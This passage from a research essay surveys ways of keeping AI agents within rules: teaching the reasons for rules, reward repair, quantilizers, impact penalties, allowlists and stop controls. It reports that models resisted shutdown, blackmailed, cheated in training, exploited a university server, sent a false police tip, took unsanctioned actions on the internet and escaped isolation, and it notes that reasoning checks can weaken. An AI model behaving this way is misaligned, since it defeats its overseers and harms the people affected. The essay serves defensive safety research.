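The closest small-scale replication supports Anthropic's result. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models with about 4 billion parameters on three behaviours: putting final answers in a box, showing concern for animals, and resisting shutdown. The paper reports that a behaviour transferred better when training included the reason for it than when the model saw only examples. Since resisting shutdown was one of the three, the method appears to work for bad behaviours too, and a mistaken reason might spread just as well.

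Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents and on advice-style chats, starting from a short list of desirable traits. The researchers then ran four tests that differed from the training examples. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions. In another, it was under pressure to break constraints to meet a performance target. Training on chats improved the results on all four tests, and training on documents improved most of them. But the team got no benefit from documents for many weeks, and some early versions damaged the model's general abilities. Such damage can distort a safety test, because a model that can no longer use its tools properly may appear to be refusing to misuse them.

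Training a model on documents about a constitution can also improve how it handles requests the documents never mention. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, put what a model learned from such documents into a small add-on. The training included no harmful requests, yet the add-on made the model better at resisting attempts to trick it into answering them, especially in long conversations. Developers can adjust the add-on's strength, but a stronger setting also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

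OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result in March 2026. OpenAI trained one copy of a model on about 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs chose to behave well, and another on the same number in which they chose to behave badly. A third copy was trained on neither set. OpenAI then trained all three in reasoning, with no separate safety training.

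On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the two sets of documents led to similar scores, which were at least as good as those without documents. On agent tests, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. Because stories of bad AIs sometimes helped as much as stories of good ones, OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

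The documents included the AIs' reasons for their choices but didn't teach a set of principles specific to the model being trained. Anthropic's documents did, and Anthropic followed them with other safety training. Either difference could explain why Anthropic's results were better.

### Rules the model had read but never practised

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a task in which two motives could explain the same examples, as with the reward button in the reply to Armstrong. A model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter, which divides the work among qualified crews and never mentions price, or choose the cheapest crew.

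The researchers first trained models on 190 million tokens of documents describing AI dispatchers who followed either the charter or the price. They then gave the models ordinary training in following instructions, followed by 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. Finally, they tested the models on cases where the two differed. A model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and a model trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents determined which rule each model followed when the examples fit both, which is roughly what Armstrong wanted from a learner.

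The researchers also tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. The charter has seven clauses, and the examples in this experiment demonstrated five of them. Models learned those five from the examples whether or not they had read the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while for Gemma 3 27B the figures were 37% and 26%. Some of that gain came from worked cases in the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced the cases for those two clauses with general descriptions.

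In a second setting, models read about an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons. They then practised half of its unusual rules, and as they did, they followed the other half less often than before.

These are hard tests for the idea that reasons generalize, because many of the rules are arbitrary. Someone who knows that the charter is meant to share work fairly still couldn't guess that its rules compare days since a crew's last voyage before recent deferrals. "Don't break blue vases" follows much more directly from the purpose of "don't break white vases". The results are more discouraging for a developer who hopes to list many specific rules in a document and demonstrate only a few.

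### Reciting a rule and following it

Reading the charter didn't protect a model from a few examples that contradicted it. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose a cheaper crew over the one the charter called for, the model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. The reverse experiment reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

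The model's conclusion was in one sense reasonable, because those 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished between the two motives, and all of them favoured price. But developers can't easily guarantee that a large training set has no such examples. In the number-puzzle experiment, a few accidental examples of cheating were enough to lead several models to cheat.

The conflicting examples also changed how the model treated the charter. When trained only on ambiguous examples, the model kept choosing the charter's crew even as that crew became more expensive, so the charter worked like a constraint. After training that included the 2% of conflicting examples, the model went against the charter more often as the price difference grew, so the charter worked like a penalty.

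None of this was visible in conversation. The model that followed the charter and the one that had largely abandoned it recited and endorsed the rules at about the same rate. Some models that reasoned before answering quoted phrases from the charter and then chose the cheapest crew. Google DeepMind likewise found that its early models could name the desired traits before they reliably showed them. Kutasov and colleagues report a closer link, in that models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less often. Still, a developer can't assume that a model that explains a rule well will follow it.

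Reading the model's reasoning may also become a weaker check. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could then weigh a rule against its task without leaving a written trace.

### Fixes that spread without a stated reason

A patch can carry over to new situations even if nobody explains it, as the penalty in the number puzzle did. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded an OpenAI model for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects it hadn't trained on, and the improvement persisted when people or other models pressured it.

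Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents worked on one problem at a time but had to improve the model's results on several tests of it at once, without reducing the model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several tests may have helped, because a trick that works on only one gains little. Kutasov and colleagues' first patch had no such check, since its examples all resembled a single family of tests.

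Teaching the reason for a rule seems to help least when the training reward favours the wrong behaviour. In a version of the dispatch task, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples with RL, rewarding choices that satisfied both motives. Without written reasoning, the documents about the charter raised charter-following by only 8%, compared with 34% after training on examples. Every model came to choose the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases, even though the reward didn't favour price over the charter. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating, and they say developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

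## Which plant remedies carry over to AI agents

Plant staff can't explain a rule to a linear program (LP), so they rely on other remedies. All of these have possible counterparts for AI agents, but some depend on features that agents lack.

In the clearest plant and AI cases, a patch removed some options or made them less rewarding but left the objective unchanged, and the optimizer found another way to pursue it. Arbital describes the same pattern in people who expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of the law. After a profitable practice is banned, they often adopt one that barely escapes the ban. The optimizer's choice of substitute differs between cases.

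### Three meanings of "nearest"

In Arbital's usage, the nearest unblocked strategy is the one most similar in form to the forbidden one, such as giving people cocaine instead of heroin. A linear program (LP) switches to the option with the next highest score regardless of similarity, even if that reverses the direction of several moves. A model in training tends to switch to a cheat that it already produces fairly often and that still earns a reward.

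These can be three different options. Suppose a developer blocks a coding model's favourite cheat and three others remain (the figures are invented):

| Remaining cheat | Reward | How often the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A reworded version of the blocked cheat | 0.9 | Once in 10,000 answers |
| An unrelated, very effective trick | 1.0 | Once in a million answers |
| An unrelated, clumsy trick | 0.8 | Once in 50 answers |

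Reinforcement learning (RL) will probably strengthen the clumsy trick first, even though the reworded version is nearest in form and an LP would choose the very effective trick. If the model writes 256 answers per training step, it will produce the clumsy trick about five times per step, the reworded version once in 39 steps and the very effective trick once in about 3,900 steps.

Each optimizer needs a different method for checking a patch. An engineer can solve the linear program again with the new limit. A developer can sample many answers from a model and see which remaining cheats appear and earn a reward. Testing reworded versions of the forbidden behaviour is a useful check on patches to written rules, but for these optimizers it would reveal only the substitute that resembles that behaviour.

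### Where the cases differ

| Optimizer | Possible moves | Measure of the quantity of concern | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery controller | A short list of manipulated variables | Engineers can often add one | None, until engineers change it |
| Coding model in training | Any program it can write | Tests, which may have gaps | Improves with training |
| SocioHack model | Any plan it can write | None for harm to other people | Improves with training |
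| Deployed agent | Anything its tools allow | Rare outside narrow tasks | Fixed during a task, but developers release stronger models |

Refinery staff can clamp every variable to stop a controller from routing around a constraint, but nobody could list every action available to an agent that writes and runs its own programs. Developers also replace models often, so they need to retest rules that worked with the previous model.

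### Limiting outcomes and repairing the reward

In a plant, the most direct remedy is to limit the quantity that matters. For an agent, this would mean limiting a result, such as total spending, instead of forbidding particular actions. If a user sets a budget of $200 for a trip, the agent can't get around it by changing booking sites, since every purchase counts towards the same total. The coding experiments support this approach, since Beigi and colleagues' complete tests nearly ended the cheating, while partial patches barely reduced it.

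The limit needs a measure that the optimizer can't satisfy in an unintended way. A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* retells a researcher's story about a robot learning to put a block into a slot. The robot had learned to recognize success through its cameras, and it then held the block where it only looked as if it were in the slot. The commenter thinks the researchers fixed this by adding the robot's joint positions, which is much like giving a plant a second sensor.

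Many results that matter to an agent's user, such as whether an email will offend a client, have no measure. Others become clear too late to correct. A refinery's controller predicts where a temperature is heading and can hold back before the temperature reaches its limit. An agent's software can count the messages the agent has posted, but it can't undo a post that revealed private code. Developers still need to limit irreversible actions directly.

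Developers can also repair the training reward, as Cursor did when Composer asked too many questions. *RLVP* (2026), a paper on training with penalties, recommends penalizing specific actions that software can check, such as running a destructive command, rather than a lack of progress. Training must also keep rewarding finished tasks. When the researchers used a penalty alone, the model completed no tasks in any training run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty.

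The paper also recommends rewarding the correct behaviour and making sure the model sometimes tries it. Without these additions, the penalty did not reliably produce models that avoided the bad action and still finished the task. The same would apply to an agent whose permitted route is closed. If the agent almost never stops and reports the problem, a reward for such reports has nothing to reinforce, so developers might first have to train it on written examples of them.

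### An order of priority

Plant engineers rank constraints so that a controller can't violate an important one to satisfy a minor one. Developers similarly tell models whose instructions take precedence, usually putting the developer's above the user's and both above any text the agent finds on a website. The ranking can also include goals. If "stay within your permissions" outranks "finish the task", an agent that can't do both should leave the task unfinished.

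However, a plant's software applies the ranking at every calculation, while a language model has only learned to follow one. In Baines and colleagues' dispatch task, a few conflicting examples were enough to make a model trade off its charter against price. An agent can also lose its most important instruction, as Summer Yue's apparently did. A ranking also doesn't prevent rerouting when the agent can satisfy the wording of every instruction at once. None of the experiments described so far isolated the effect of a stated order, so the case for stating one rests mainly on the plant analogy.

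### Choosing from what a trusted person might do

Some plant controllers penalise moves away from their current state. An agent could instead stay close to the normal behaviour of somebody its designers trust. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer for this purpose. *New paper* (2015), a post from MIRI, the alignment research institute where Taylor worked, explains the idea. The designers start with a baseline, such as a set of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the objective and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the person might have done.

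Picking from the top tenth can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was in the baseline. In general,

probability under the quantilizer ≤ probability under the baseline / q

and, as long as hidden effects can only be harmful,

expected harm ≤ the baseline's expected harm / q

At q = 0.1, the expected harm is therefore at most ten times the baseline's, and at q = 0.01 at most a hundred times. If a person would use a dangerous workaround once in a million tasks, a 0.1-quantilizer uses it at most once in 100,000, however well the workaround scores. An ordinary optimizer would use it whenever it scored best. The designers don't have to anticipate the workaround, which is the main attraction for anyone worried about unblocked strategies.

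The quantilizer protects much less against common shortcuts. If staff borrow a colleague's password in 2% of tasks, and doing so always puts the result in the top tenth, the quantilizer will borrow a password in 20% of tasks.

The guarantee also weakens over a long task if the agent applies the method to each step separately. Suppose a workaround takes three unusual steps and a person takes each with a probability of 1 in 100. The person completes all three once in a million attempts. A quantilizer could make each step ten times as likely and complete the workaround once in a thousand attempts. Applying the method to whole plans keeps the total increase to a factor of ten, but the agent then has to compare plans before it knows what it will encounter. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

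*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the condition about hidden effects. If half of a person's usual actions have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100, the average is zero, so the baseline looks safe. But if the harmful half scores higher on the objective, a quantilizer will choose only from that half. When hidden effects can be good or bad, only plain imitation of the baseline has a guarantee.

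Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one task, the reward encouraged a hopping robot to lean forward, so an ordinary RL agent leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations per task, and they beat the RL agent on the true goal in all three. They clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, and only with q at 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. This is weak evidence that quantilizing adds much for a designer who already has good demonstrations.

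How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a reply on Forethought's newsletter. A simple approximation is to have a model write N answers and use the one that scores highest. This makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so using ten answers gives the same limit as q = 0.1. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that choosing from more answers can first improve the true quality of the result and then reduce it, because the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

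*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers by adding a penalty. When a small language model had up to 512 answers to choose from, a penalty weight of about 0.6 to 0.8 generally gave the best results. Selecting on the score alone led to more reward hacking, and selecting on familiarity alone gave worse answers.

### When the baseline is itself a model

Developers commonly use a related penalty when they train language models with RL. The penalty rises as the model departs from an earlier version of itself, which learned mainly by predicting text. If the earlier version would take an action with probability p, always taking that action incurs a penalty proportional to ln(1/p). This logarithm is 6.9 for a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 for one in a million, so an action that is a thousand times rarer incurs only twice the penalty. A large enough reward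 can therefore outweigh the penalty, but it can't override a quantilizer's limit.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem. The earlier version only imitates people, so in an unfamiliar situation it can't predict exactly what they would do and gives some probability to actions they would never take. If it gives such an action a probability of 1%, an agent that takes the action 1% of the time gets no penalty, even though none of the people would do so.

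Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealized imitator. Once something simple but unprecedented happens, an agent can switch to behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward while incurring only a small total penalty. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening. They think today's systems are too weak to show the full failure, but they trained a language model with this kind of penalty and described the resulting behaviour as "not catastrophic, but it is bad". In SocioHack, a penalty of this kind also had little effect on how many loopholes the model found.

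An agent that finds its usual route closed may well be in an unfamiliar situation, where this penalty protects least. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when unsure what the trusted person would do. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version is impossible to compute, and they had no practical approximation to test.

### Penalizing large effects

An impact penalty compares the results of the agent's actions with what would have happened otherwise. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as:

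reward = task reward − λ × distance from the baseline state

The baseline is usually the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing, and λ sets how heavily distance from it is penalized. One measure of distance counts how many states the agent has made unreachable, so breaking a vase is penalized more than moving it. Another, attainable utility preservation, measures how much the agent has changed its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Like a quantilizer, an impact penalty would discourage harmful workarounds that nobody had listed.

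Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a motorway, where inaction would probably cause a crash. Inaction is also unsafe in a refinery, and it would be for an agent in charge of a busy computer network. Somebody has to design a safe default for each such task, which is slow and sometimes impossible.

The penalty can also lead an agent to undo its own work. In one example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The robot collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have fallen if the robot had done nothing. Measuring the penalty from the previous moment instead of the start removes this incentive, but it also removes the agent's reason to close a front door it has opened. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

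In a chaotic system such as the weather, any action eventually changes almost everything. A large λ would then stop the agent from acting at all, while a small one would hardly distinguish a harmless action from a disastrous one.

Arbital's *Low impact* warns that an impact penalty can have its own nearest unblocked strategy, a plan much like the forbidden one that does not count as an impact. For example, two agents might have the same task, each ready to take over if the other stops. Each calculates that the task would get done without it, so each counts its own impact as almost zero. The penalty then restrains neither agent, however large their combined effect.

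Most impact measures also need a full description of the environment's state. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) concludes that this has limited them to fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, where an agent moves around a board of squares. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language-model agents and adjust the penalty's weight after each observed result.

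Even an imperfect measure could help people decide what to check. Arbital suggests having the system list its plan's largest expected effects for the operators, in order of size. This list would resemble the preview a plant operator could see before changing a limit.

### Listing what is allowed

A list of forbidden actions fails when the agent finds an unwanted action that isn't on it. An allowlist permits only the actions on it, so it also blocks those nobody anticipated. Plants do something similar when a safety system gives the controller no way to move certain valves.

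Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* uses burritos to illustrate the advantage of staying close to good examples. If the designers show an AI a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin and mark it as bad, the AI may still consider one with ricin acceptable, so a list of bad examples would have to cover every poison. Ordinary good burritos contain none of these poisons, so an AI that stays close to them avoids even the poisons nobody thought of. The AI still needs a rule broad enough to allow a new burrito that isn't an exact copy of the good examples.

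Arbital proposes applying the same principle to an AI's plans. The AI should prefer steps that resemble approved ones, such as buying ingredients and cooking them, and ask the user before taking an unusual step. It warns that a powerful optimizer might still find something dangerous within the approved category.

Limiting an agent to familiar methods makes it less useful. One commenter on *Open subproblems* thinks a conservative system would be at "a significant disadvantage" against one without such limits. People use general-purpose agents largely because they don't want to specify every step, and a limited agent can't discover better methods. Google's data-centre controller saved energy partly through methods that surprised the staff.

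Ordinary software can enforce a list of what an AI agent is allowed to do. Workloft's *Scope-bind* (2026) describes a system that a company built for its own agents. Each job comes with a list of permitted action types, files, internet hosts and database tables. A program checks every tool call against the list before the call runs. A short list of forbidden items, such as files containing passwords, overrides the permissions. The check doesn't use a language model, so an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one.

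The company tested the system on 30 cases designed to tempt an agent beyond its job and on 20 legitimate calls. The system flagged all 30 attempts and none of the legitimate calls. With so few cases, the true rate of missed attempts could be as high as about 10%, and the rate of false alarms about 14%. The company wrote the tests itself, and it acknowledges that a disguised command could hide a file's name from the checker.

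A list of permitted hosts would have stopped some of the workarounds Anthropic found on real websites. Claude could not have used a link-shortening service or sent the police a false tip unless those sites were on the list. But Mythos Preview needed a university's server for its task and exploited a flaw in it, so that server would have been on the list. Preventing the exploit would require a permission limited to the tool's normal requests. Permission to run any program the agent writes is also too broad, because it allows nearly everything.

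Too much access was also part of the problem in the UK AI Security Institute's test. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) reports that the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They didn't have to escape the test environment, because it already gave them more access than they were authorized to use. In OpenAI's research tests, by contrast, models got around the controls meant to isolate them. A permission system therefore needs to be protected like a plant's safety system, so that the optimizer can't change its settings.

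### Stopping, asking and getting permission again

Some plant controllers switch off when they lose a critical measurement, and an agent could similarly stop and ask when a permitted route closes. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, many of the agents that asked did so only after overstepping, so a stop rule shouldn't rely entirely on the agent to notice that it needs permission.

Soto (2026) observes in *When One Task Becomes Another* that an agent can keep pursuing a legitimate goal while its workarounds exceed the authority it had for the original task. She would therefore require the agent to get new authorization from the surrounding system whenever the task changes materially. She distinguishes this failure from one in which the agent misidentifies the scope of its authority, and argues that the two need different controls.

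The difficult part is recognizing a material change. Software could check for visible signs, such as a new website, a different user account, a first attempt to change data rather than read it, or any new approach after a refusal. These checks would often catch a move from a practice form to a real one, but they might miss a malicious request to an approved server if it looked like the agent's earlier requests.

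Too many checks would also make people careless. If only one request in a hundred involves a real overstep, a user may start approving them all without reading. Combining the check with an allowlist would help, because the agent would need to ask only about actions outside the list.

Operators also need a reliable way to stop an agent. SmarterArticles reports that when an agent was deleting Yue's emails, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. A plant's emergency shutdown doesn't rely on the optimizer to carry it out, and an agent's stop control could likewise cut off its tools directly.

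Stopping abruptly can leave a job in a dangerous state, such as a half-finished change to a database. Arbital suggests that a system should plan so that it can switch to a low-impact version of its plan at any time. An agent changing a database might save a copy first, then make the changes in stages that it can reverse.

### Testing and reviewing rules

Engineers can calculate the effect of a clamp, but developers have to run an agent to see how it responds to a new rule. They need to measure how often it breaks the rule, how often it still completes the task honestly, and which new methods it uses. If they measured only violations, they would not notice when a rule also stops honest work, as the strict instruction did in the number-puzzle experiment.

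Detecting rare workarounds takes many runs. If a developer sees none in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 workarounds a day for an agent that meets the restriction 10,000 times a day.

Workloft introduced its permission checks in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. This shows whether a rule would interfere with legitimate work. The company plans to enforce each job's permission list once it has proved reliable. But because nothing is blocked yet, the agent has no reason to look for another route. To see how an agent routes around a rule, a developer has to enforce the rule in a test environment with realistic tools but no access to real accounts.

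Rules also need review after release. People who run agents often add an instruction after each mistake, much as plant operators add clamps. They could give each instruction an owner, a reason and an expiry date. Old instructions can cause problems because a long list takes up space in the agent's context window and may contain contradictions.

As with clamps, testing rules one at a time can mislead, because two rules may prevent the same mistake. Testing every pair in a list of 20 rules would take 190 comparisons, each with enough runs to detect a rare failure. Replacing several overlapping rules with one permission that software enforces may take less work.
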